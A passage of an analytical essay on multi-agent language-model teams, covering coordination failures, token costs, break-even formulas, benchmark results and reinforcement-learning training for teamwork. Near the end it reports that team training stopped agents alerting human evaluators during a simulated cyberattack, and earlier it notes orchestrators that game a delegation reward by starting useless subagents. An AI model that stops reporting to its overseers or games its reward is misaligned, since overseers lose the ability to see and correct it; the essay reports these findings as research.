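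A newer count, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), covers only debates that ended with a wrong answer. Of these 3,211 debates, 94.9% included a failure to correct an earlier mistake and 83.4% included a faulty group decision, such as agreeing too soon. The first figure is high partly by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has left a mistake uncorrected.

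Of 500 debates that ended correctly, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. But the agents agreed too soon in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and they kept a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. All the models were open-weight, and some had as few as 3 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the strongest current models.

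Increasing the number of debaters from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. On two sets of questions that require chaining several facts, letting the agents look up evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Retrieved documents, unlike additional debaters, may provide facts that were not in any agent's prompt.

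## How much of the budget coordination consumes

Even a team that avoids these failures uses part of its budget on coordination, which a lone worker doesn't need. This may be one reason two workers solved fewer OlympiadBench mathematics problems than one worker that wrote as many tokens as the two combined.

### Where the tokens go

The table separates five costs, because they grow at different rates as a team gets larger.

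| Cost | Example | Growth with n workers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing plans and messages | Alice offers to count the multiples of 3 | In proportion to n |
| Reading other workers' text | Bob reads the offer | With n², if everyone reads everything |
| Copying context | Every agent gets the full specification of a program | In proportion to n |
| Duplicating work | Two agents write the same function | Depends on how the team divides the task |
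| Merging | One agent combines the parts and tests the result | With the number of parts and the conflicts between them |

Reading grows fastest. If each worker writes m tokens of messages and all the others read them, the team writes nm tokens but reads

n(n − 1)m.

If each worker writes 1,000 tokens and reads what all the others write, two workers read 2,000 tokens in total, four read 12,000 and eight read 56,000. More generally, Dubey (2026) notes in *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* that n agents that all receive a context of length L process nL tokens, and that L itself grows with n when every agent adds to the context. A leader that passes on short summaries can keep the reading roughly proportional to n, but it may leave out something a worker needs.

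Agents also reread their own histories. With most commercial services, the software sends the whole conversation again for every model call. If an agent makes k calls and each adds a tokens, it reads

a × k(k + 1)/2

tokens in total. For 100 calls that add 1,000 tokens each, this comes to 5.05 million, although only 100,000 of those tokens are new. Two agents that made 50 calls each would read 2.55 million. Dividing a job can therefore save on reading, as long as the team makes no more calls than one agent would.

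Agents on long coding projects read far more than they write. According to slides from UT Austin, Carlini's 16 agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million while building their compiler, or about 14 read for each one written. The input includes source files, test results and the agents' own histories, so only part of it is coordination.

Providers usually charge much less for rereading text that they have stored in a cache. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) therefore calculates the price of a team's work as

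cost = N_new·p_new + N_store·p_store + N_reread·p_reread + N_out·p_out,

where the four N are the numbers of new input tokens, tokens stored in the cache, tokens reread from it and output tokens, and each p is the price of one such token. Two runs with similar token totals can differ several-fold in dollars, so a team that uses ten times the tokens does not necessarily cost ten times as much.

A shared cache like the one in Hogwild! removes a different part of the computation spent on reading, because the model does not have to process the same text again for every reader. But all the workers' text still has to fit in one context window. If the window holds 32,000 tokens and the prompt takes up 2,000, a lone worker can write 30,000 tokens, but four workers can write an average of only 7,500 each. Four agents with separate windows of that size could each write 30,000 tokens, minus whatever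 they read from each other.

### When a team breaks even

In a hypothetical example, four workers each spend 25% of their tokens on coordination, and 30% of the rest duplicates other workers' work. The useful share of each worker's tokens is 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. Together, they use four times as many tokens as one worker that wastes nothing, but do only 2.1 times as much useful work.

In general, if n workers spend a share c on coordination and a share d of the rest is duplicated work, they do

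U = n(1 − c)(1 − d)

times one worker's useful work. If the job divides evenly and all the workers write at the same speed, the team finishes first when U is above 1. The team in the example needs 1/2.1 = 48% of the lone worker's time. Merging comes on top of that. If it takes a further 10% of the lone worker's time, the total is 58%, and the speedup falls from 2.1 to about 1.7.

The condition for saving money is much stricter. For each token of useful work, the team uses

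n/U = 1/((1 − c)(1 − d))

tokens, which is 1.9 in the example and can never be less than 1. A team can only be cheaper if the lone worker wastes tokens too, for instance by pursuing a bad approach for too long. If a share g of the lone worker's tokens is useful, the team is cheaper when

(1 − c)(1 − d) > g.

In the example, the lone worker would have to waste almost half its tokens before the team became the cheaper choice.

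Most teams that have any advantage over a lone worker are probably faster but more expensive, so whether to use one depends on the value of time. If a lone worker that wastes nothing needs H hours and K dollars, the team saves H(1 − 1/U) hours and costs an extra K(n/U − 1) dollars. For a job of ten hours and $100, the team in the example saves 5.2 hours for an extra $90, so it is worth using if each hour saved is worth more than about $17.

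c rises as the team grows. Suppose each worker spends one twelfth of its tokens coordinating with each teammate, which again makes c 25% for a team of four. With d still at 30%, a team of six does 2.45 times the useful work of one worker, and a team of seven does the same amount as a team of six. A team of 13 would have no tokens left for the task.

The formula can also estimate waste from a measured speedup. Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8* reports a test by Anthropic in which agents rebuilt programs from scratch. Three agents reached a 60% pass rate about 1.8 times as fast as one. If a lone agent wasted nothing, about 60% (1.8/3) of each team member's time was useful, and the rest went to coordination, duplicated work or waiting.

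### How much room the task needs

Coordination text can also lower accuracy if it takes up space the task needs. Lelis and Cabral-Carvalho (2026) measured this in *RCWT* with prompts fixed at 4,096 tokens. Each prompt had 337 tokens of instructions, part of a technical specification, and invented coordination text such as agent messages and role descriptions. The more coordination text they added, the more of the specification they had to cut. Three models then wrote an analysis, and a judge checked it for eight facts from the specification.

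Accuracy stayed close to its starting level with moderate amounts of coordination text, then dropped sharply as the amount grew. When coordination text took up 3,383 tokens, only 376 were left for the specification, and accuracy had fallen by 34 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1 mini.

What mattered was the number of tokens left for the task, not the percentage taken up by coordination. Lelis and Cabral-Carvalho describe the midpoint of the drop as

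p = 1 − θ/W,

where p is the share of coordination text, W the length of the prompt and θ the number of tokens the task needs. With θ at about 600, the midpoint is 85% for a prompt of 4,096 tokens and 96% for one of 16,384. The measured midpoints were close to these values.

A second test kept the whole specification and let the prompt grow. All 150 calls returned all eight facts, even those with 13,262 tokens of coordination text around 698 tokens of task. The earlier drop therefore came mainly from cutting the specification short, not from distraction.

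Looking up facts is easy, though, and the second test also required them in a simpler format. Coordination text may be more distracting when a model has to reason. On sets of ten school mathematics questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 60% to 40% when coordination text made up a quarter of the prompt, even though the prompt still included every question in full.

For most tasks, it should be enough for the software to reserve space for the task's text before adding any messages. This keeps the messages from crowding out the text, but reading them still uses as much of the budget.

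### What teams use in practice

Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent, and attributes the increase to copying context to each agent, exchanging messages and summarising results for handoffs. In one of its experiments, agents acting as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens for coordination than for the work itself.

A team can use an even larger multiple of a single agent's tokens when the task is small. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) compared a single agent with a team on code review, using agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools. The single agent used 3,667 tokens on average to write a review comment, and the team used 35,031. The single agent used 2,571 tokens to revise code in response to a comment, and the team used 50,407, almost 20 times as many.

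Such multiples are meaningful only if single agents and teams do the same work. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams, but only because the most token-heavy tasks were all single-agent tasks. The team tasks used a moderate number of tokens but took the longest.

The choice of measure can also make large teams look efficient. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications with a Kimi K2 model. They call a team size optimal when it uses the fewest tokens per agent, which was usually about eight agents. But total token use kept rising with team size and was lowest for a single agent. For example, if one agent needs 100,000 tokens and eight agents need 50,000 each, the larger team uses half as many tokens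 per agent but four times as many in total.

Some of the coordination overhead is avoidable. In *Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration via System One-Guided Computational Division of Labor*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) used small models for decisions such as what to do next and when to stop, and GPT-4o only for the reasoning. None of the models needed training for the task. The system used 45% to 97% fewer GPT-4o tokens than three other multi-agent systems, depending on the system and benchmark. This comparison does not show that it uses fewer tokens than a single agent. Its workers also take turns, so it does not save time through parallel work.

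### A team or more effort

Running a team of agents is partly a way to use more tokens. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests of its 2025 research system, the number of tokens used explained about 80% of the differences in performance. The same money could instead pay for longer reasoning by one agent or for a better model.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares these options on 50 web applications that agents had to build from written specifications. In a team, a lead agent could give parts of the job to up to five subagents at a time. The score is the share of tests the finished application passed. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons.

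| Model and effort | Setup | Score | Mean cost per application | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | One agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | One agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | One agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
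| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | One agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Of the four differences in score, only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. The other three results don't rule out a real effect. For Opus at maximum effort, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

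Most of the extra money went to rereading cached tokens. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million of them per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent, presumably because the subagents made many more calls.

Raising a single Sol agent's effort to the maximum improved the score more than using a team did, but each point cost more. At medium effort, going from one agent to a team added 7.3 points for an extra $1.85, or about 25 cents a point. Raising the single agent's effort to the maximum added 11.4 points for an extra $3.60, or about 32 cents a point, and took three times as long. The medium-effort team is a sensible choice for a user who can accept a score of 85%.

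At maximum effort, the Sol team scored about the same as the single agent and finished almost 11 minutes sooner for an extra $3.72, or roughly $21 per hour saved. Changing the model was better than either option, since a single Opus agent at medium effort scored about as well as Sol's best team in less time and for less than half the price.

Opus's teams were slower than its single agents. Opus's lead agent usually began by writing down how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves, while Sol's lead handed out the parts within the first few minutes. Opus's approach may have prevented some errors, but each wave had to wait for the one before, so the teams lost most of the time they could have saved.

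### Equal budgets

Vals AI let teams spend more than single agents. In Tran and Kiela's equal-budget tests, with a limit of 500 reasoning tokens, a lone agent averaged 39% and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38%. The lone agent also used far fewer tokens than the teams, even though their limits were equal.

Those agents answered questions without tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to use tools, on six benchmarks and with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked alone, and the software joined their results without checking them. Centralised teams had a leader. In decentralised teams, all agents could message each other. Hybrid teams combined a leader with messaging between agents. In the table, a turn is one exchange in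 which an agent reasons and responds.

| Design | Turns | Average success | Success per token (single agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 100 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% | 63 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 47.7% | 35 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 46.3% | 32 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 20 |

Kim and colleagues define overhead as the percentage by which a team's turns exceed a single agent's. It ranged from 58% for independent agents to 515% for hybrid teams. They also fitted a formula for the number of turns,

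T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724,

by which doubling a large team multiplies its turns by about 3.3. The fit hides big differences between designs, though. Three agents took an average of 11.4 turns if they worked independently and 26.1 if they could all message each other.

Kim and colleagues report that single agents and teams in this experiment had an equal allowance of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. But decentralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents while having only about a third as many successes per token, so they must have used nearly three times as many tokens. The allowance evidently excluded some tokens, possibly those in messages. If so, a comparison at an equal total number of tokens would have been less favourable to the teams.

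The results behind these averages also varied widely by task. In financial analysis, success rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a centralised team. One agent could follow the news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could study the effects on operations. In a Minecraft planning task, success fell from 56.8% with one agent to 28.2% with a centralised team and 17.0% with independent agents. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

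*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) found a similar mix of gains and losses with GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks, but it did not try to equalise token counts.

As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues suggest that more agents are unlikely to help when a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule was correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in programming and command-line work. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents it as a practical rule, not a universal principle. That seems right, because Sol's medium-effort team improved on a single agent that already passed 77.6% of its tests. A low single-agent score does not guarantee a gain either. On the command-line tasks, single agents averaged 34.4% and centralised teams 27.8%.

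### When one context is not enough

A team is more likely to save tokens when a single agent would have to keep a lot of irrelevant text in its context. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens, which the agent rereads with every further call. A subagent could read the history and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. If the diagnosis took another 20 calls, the main agent would avoid rereading about 38,000 tokens, though the subagent would use some tokens on its one short task.

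Tran and Kiela argue on theoretical grounds for single agents, but they allow that a good summary may be more useful than a full context that the model uses badly.

Anthropic therefore recommends dividing work by the context it needs. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, since it already has the relevant context. Research on Asian and European markets can go to two agents, because neither needs the other's sources. A separate tester also works well if it only has to run the finished program and needs no information about how the program was written.

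Dividing the context can reduce accuracy as well as add tokens. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compares two agents that each have part of the information with one agent that has all of it. Across 32 tasks and 11 models, the pairs did worse because of how they conducted their conversations, not because they reasoned poorly. A prompt aimed at one stage of the conversation recovered part of the loss without retraining.

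The need for a team also depends on how well one agent can manage its own context. Anthropic notes that compaction, in which the software condenses an agent's older history, already lets single agents work for much longer. An agent with dozens of tools can also search for the one it needs instead of keeping every tool's description in its prompt, which Anthropic says can cut token use by up to 85%.

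## What training for teamwork adds to prompting

Training can improve a team only where its members lack a skill. In CooperBench, an agent promised to add a check and never wrote it, which a better-trained model might have done. Carlini's agents had a different problem when they tried to compile the Linux kernel with their own compiler. There was only one task to do, so they all hit the same bug. Training cannot shorten a chain of functions that depend on each other, or let an agent read files in its partner's separate copy. At best, it could teach a model to recognise such jobs and leave them to one agent.

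### Epoch AI's prediction

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that prompted teams are a temporary stage. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the prompt assigned roles, such as finding citations, and set the number of agents to start. Epoch AI compares such instructions to "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to prompts until training made it unnecessary. An agent in the middle of a task also has more information about how many helpers it needs than the person who wrote the prompt. Epoch AI expected that within a year or two developers might announce models trained to coordinate. It acknowledged that some customers would not pay for the extra tokens, and that large gains require tasks whose parts share little context.

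Moonshot AI and later DeepSeek made the announcements on time. These show that developers consider the training worthwhile, but not that teams need it. Stronger general models and better organisation might be enough. Lattimer and colleagues' prover, for example, solved more problems than an ordinary team with only the organisation changed. Epoch AI's analogy also fits this view, since a model that generally follows its context better may need fewer instructions about teamwork.

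*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites another example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. When a hundred agents with only messaging tools were formalising mathematics, about a dozen became leaders of smaller groups. On a different task, no such leaders emerged in the same model's team. People may still have to do some of the organising. When OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, its researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on and passed insights between groups.

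A test of the two views would compare the same model before and after team training, with the same prompt and number of tokens. Few studies come close to this.

### What the training rewards

Most team training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. Developers have to decide what counts as success.

Moonshot AI's launch page for Kimi K2.5 describes two ways this can go wrong. An orchestrator may do everything itself even though it could delegate, or, if it earns a reward for delegating, it may start many subagents without giving them useful work. Moonshot therefore used the reward

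r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf,

where r_parallel is for starting subagents, r_finish for subtasks that they complete, and r_perf for the quality of the result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that in the end only the result counts.

To favour speed, Moonshot counted only the steps that add to the waiting time. For each stage t, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

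critical steps = Σ_t (S_main,t + max_i S_sub,i,t).

If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 32 steps, although the agents took 54 in total. Splitting the 30-step job into two of 15 steps reduces the count to 17. Splitting the 10-step job instead would leave the count at 32.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a similar mix of a task score, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for delay. Zarov and colleagues used a deadline, which they extended from two hours to just over five during training. A team keeps whatever score it has earned by the deadline, so parallel work raises the score if it gets more done in time. They also penalised teams for hiring fewer agents than they were allowed, so the large number of agents the model hires is not evidence that those agents were useful.

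Rewarding parallel work can make answers worse. In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to split its reasoning into branches and then summarise them. One version of the model, when rewarded only for correct answers, used branches in 13.6% of its outputs. A reward for branching raised this to 80.3%, but the score on the AMC 2023 competition fell from 69.7% to 59.4%. Alternating between a reward for accuracy and one that also favoured branches gave 63.0% branching and a score of 67.5%.

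### Who gets the credit

When a team succeeds, it is often unclear which agent deserves the credit. A team can reach the right answer even if one member only repeated another's work.

Moonshot avoids the problem by training only the orchestrator and keeping the subagents' weights fixed. Zarov and colleagues instead train every agent in Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters. A chief executive agent and up to eight specialists share the same weights, and the agents attempt each task together 16 times. If an attempt scores above the average of the 16, training makes everything its agents wrote more likely, including useless messages. This can still work because useless messages should also appear in weaker attempts, where training makes them less likely. But the signal is noisy, and Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of attempts. They doubt that the method alone would be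 enough for hundreds of agents.

In *Collaborative Learning and Reasoning over Model Slices*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a larger model judge every step. It gives one score for the reasoning and one for the decision to continue, stop or hand over to another model. With s_t as the average of these scores and r_task as the score for the final answer, all between −1 and 1, the reward for step t is

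r_t = α·r_task + (1 − α)·s_t.

If α is 0.5, a poor step with a score of −0.6 gets a reward of 0.2 when the final answer is right and −0.8 when it is wrong. In a successful run, a good step gets a higher reward than a poor one, so the model can learn which steps helped. How well it learns this depends on how well the larger model judges the steps.

### The examples a model needs first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows, so most of these projects begin with examples. Zheng and colleagues prompted an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to write solutions with branches. It used the format correctly on 83.7% of the easy GSM8K problems but on none of 17,916 harder ones, so they fine-tuned their model on about 7,000 easy problems before moving to hard ones.

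That zero is weak evidence about whether prompted models can share hard problems, because it measures whether a model places special markers correctly. Instances of QwQ-32B shared hard problems in Hogwild!, where workers write ordinary text and the software tracks who wrote what.

Avalon-M1-Mini was trained first on 38,374 examples written by another model, GLM-5.2, and then on 30,509 tasks from 147 environments, including software projects, financial simulations and games. Wang and colleagues trained their models to imitate sample conversations produced by three copies of Qwen3-8B.

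### Before and after training

The study by Wang and colleagues has the most direct comparison. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, took turns on a problem. Across ten measures, they scored 9.37 points higher on average with training than without it.

They also repeated each other much less. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require chaining facts, training cut the share of overlapping reasoning from 48.3%, 24.1% and 55.2% for the three models to at most 0.5%. On programming tasks, the share fell from 34.8% to 7.4%, from 2.3% to 1.8% and from 17.6% to 10.7%, respectively.

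Some of the higher scores could come from practice with the tasks, but another test suggests that the sample conversations in the training taught the models to use each other's work. Without those conversations, the first answer on MuSiQue was right more often, 25.2% of the time instead of 21.0%, but the models then corrected only 171 wrong first answers, compared with 594 after the full training.

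The advantage over a single trained model was much smaller. Qwen3-14B, which has about as many parameters as the three models together, scored about one point lower on average after reinforcement learning based on its own feedback.

The results for identical copies are also mixed. Three trained copies of Qwen3-4B beat three untrained copies of Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, 36.0% to 26.4%, but lost on the mathematics test GSM-Hard, 60.6% to 71.2%. The untrained copies were twice as large, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

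Rodionov and colleagues expected training to make their inserted question about redundant work unnecessary, and the drop in overlap is consistent with that. It does not test their expectation, however, because Wang and colleagues' models take turns and can read a finished step before starting their own. Avoiding work that a partner is still doing is harder. Yandex Research still lists duplicated work and poor decisions about when to wait as likely weaknesses of untrained models, and expects that training could improve how parallel streams coordinate.

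Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of training the same base model, rather than comparing training with prompting. The model averaged 48.9% on four mathematics tests when trained to reason in parallel branches and 45.1% when trained to reason in sequence. Branching during the test may not explain the whole gain. In another run, they encouraged branching for 200 training steps and then rewarded only accuracy. The model branched less over time, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 kept rising, to a peak of 25.6%. Practice with branching may have helped it find better ways to reason even without branches.

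*ParaAgent* (2026) found a similar pattern for a single agent that calls several tools at once. With models of 4 billion parameters, parallel calls that ignored dependencies did no better than sequential calls. The trained agent, which ran only independent calls in parallel, had a success rate 12.2 points higher than the best other system of that size.

### What trained teams do better

Avalon-M1-Mini has no prompted version to compare it with, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has the same base model and was not trained with Zarov and colleagues' team software. Across 16 benchmarks, hiring up to eight specialists raised Avalon's score by an average of 3.6 points and lowered Nemotron's by 2.7. Zarov and colleagues caution that Nemotron may have struggled with the unfamiliar tools rather than with teamwork itself.

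The table compares Avalon's teams with two other ways to use more compute. One is a single agent that has to write as many tokens as the team. The other is eight agents that work separately, and the model chooses one of their answers.

| Task | One agent | Team with up to eight hires | One agent, as many tokens | Eight isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
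| Research questions (DRACO) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, a single agent given as many tokens as the team achieved about four fifths of the gain. The isolated agents scored less than a point below the team on average. So even after team training, most of the improvement in accuracy came from more computation.

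The team's clearer advantage was speed. It finished about three times as fast as the single agent with the same number of tokens and nearly twice as fast as the isolated agents, by a calculation that assumes fixed writing and reading speeds. A proof took the team 48 minutes and the single agent 132.

Training also changed how the teams organised themselves. In software projects, the share of plans that gave each agent its own component fell from 71% to 36%. Plans in which one agent owned the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. This resembles the fix that worked for Srinivasan and colleagues, who made one coder responsible for the finished program. The share of all teams with at least one review rose from 40% to 67%.

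Even with better organisation, large teams were not good at every kind of programming. On a hard set of software repairs, the score rose from 27.5% with one agent to 35.3% with up to two hires, but fell to 23.5% with up to eight. This limit probably comes from the task, though more training might change it. Zarov and colleagues did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computing, so they cannot say how much the team training itself contributed.

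A shared reward also did not make the model more cooperative in general. In a game where a large prize requires at least six of eight players to take a risk, the share of players who took the risk fell from 98% to 56% during training. In a simulated cyberattack, agents kept refusing to take part, but the share of runs in which any agent alerted the human evaluators fell from 77% to zero. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the alerts stopped because training never rewarded reports to people outside the team, but they did not test this.

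### What the makers of commercial models disclose

A commercial model that coordinates well when prompted may have been trained to coordinate. In May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* listed Kimi K2.5 as the only industrial system in its survey whose makers had explicitly disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. It did not claim that OpenAI had published such a training goal for its coding system Codex. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* attributes the later K2.6's teams of up to 300 subagents to the same training method. DeepSeek disclosed its own use of such training in September.

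These disclosures do not show what the training added. Moonshot reports that K2.5's teams finish up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, but gives no result for an untrained orchestrator. DeepSeek also compares its best teams with its best single agents. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild programs, teams met the standard within eight hours in 30.0% of attempts, and single agents did so in 20.4%. Part of that lead could come from running more agents.

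DeepSeek's training may also not carry over to other kinds of teams. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, teams of ten DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents beat independent agents on three of eight tasks, tied on three, and did worse on two at some or all budgets. DeepSeek had trained the model to work under a lead agent that creates teammates, but the teams in this study usually had no leader.

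Models from early 2025, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, are therefore better evidence about prompting alone. In September 2025, Zheng and colleagues wrote that the language models of the time had not seen parallel thinking in their training. Anyone can also download these older models and run them with different prompts, or before and after fine-tuning. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can be downloaded too, but they are weaker evidence about prompting alone.

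The same uncertainty affects the claim that general progress will solve coordination problems. Newer Claude models merged more of each other's code in Anthropic's game project, but Anthropic has not said whether those models were trained to work in teams. It could test whether such training explains the increase by running the project with a version of the model from before any such training.
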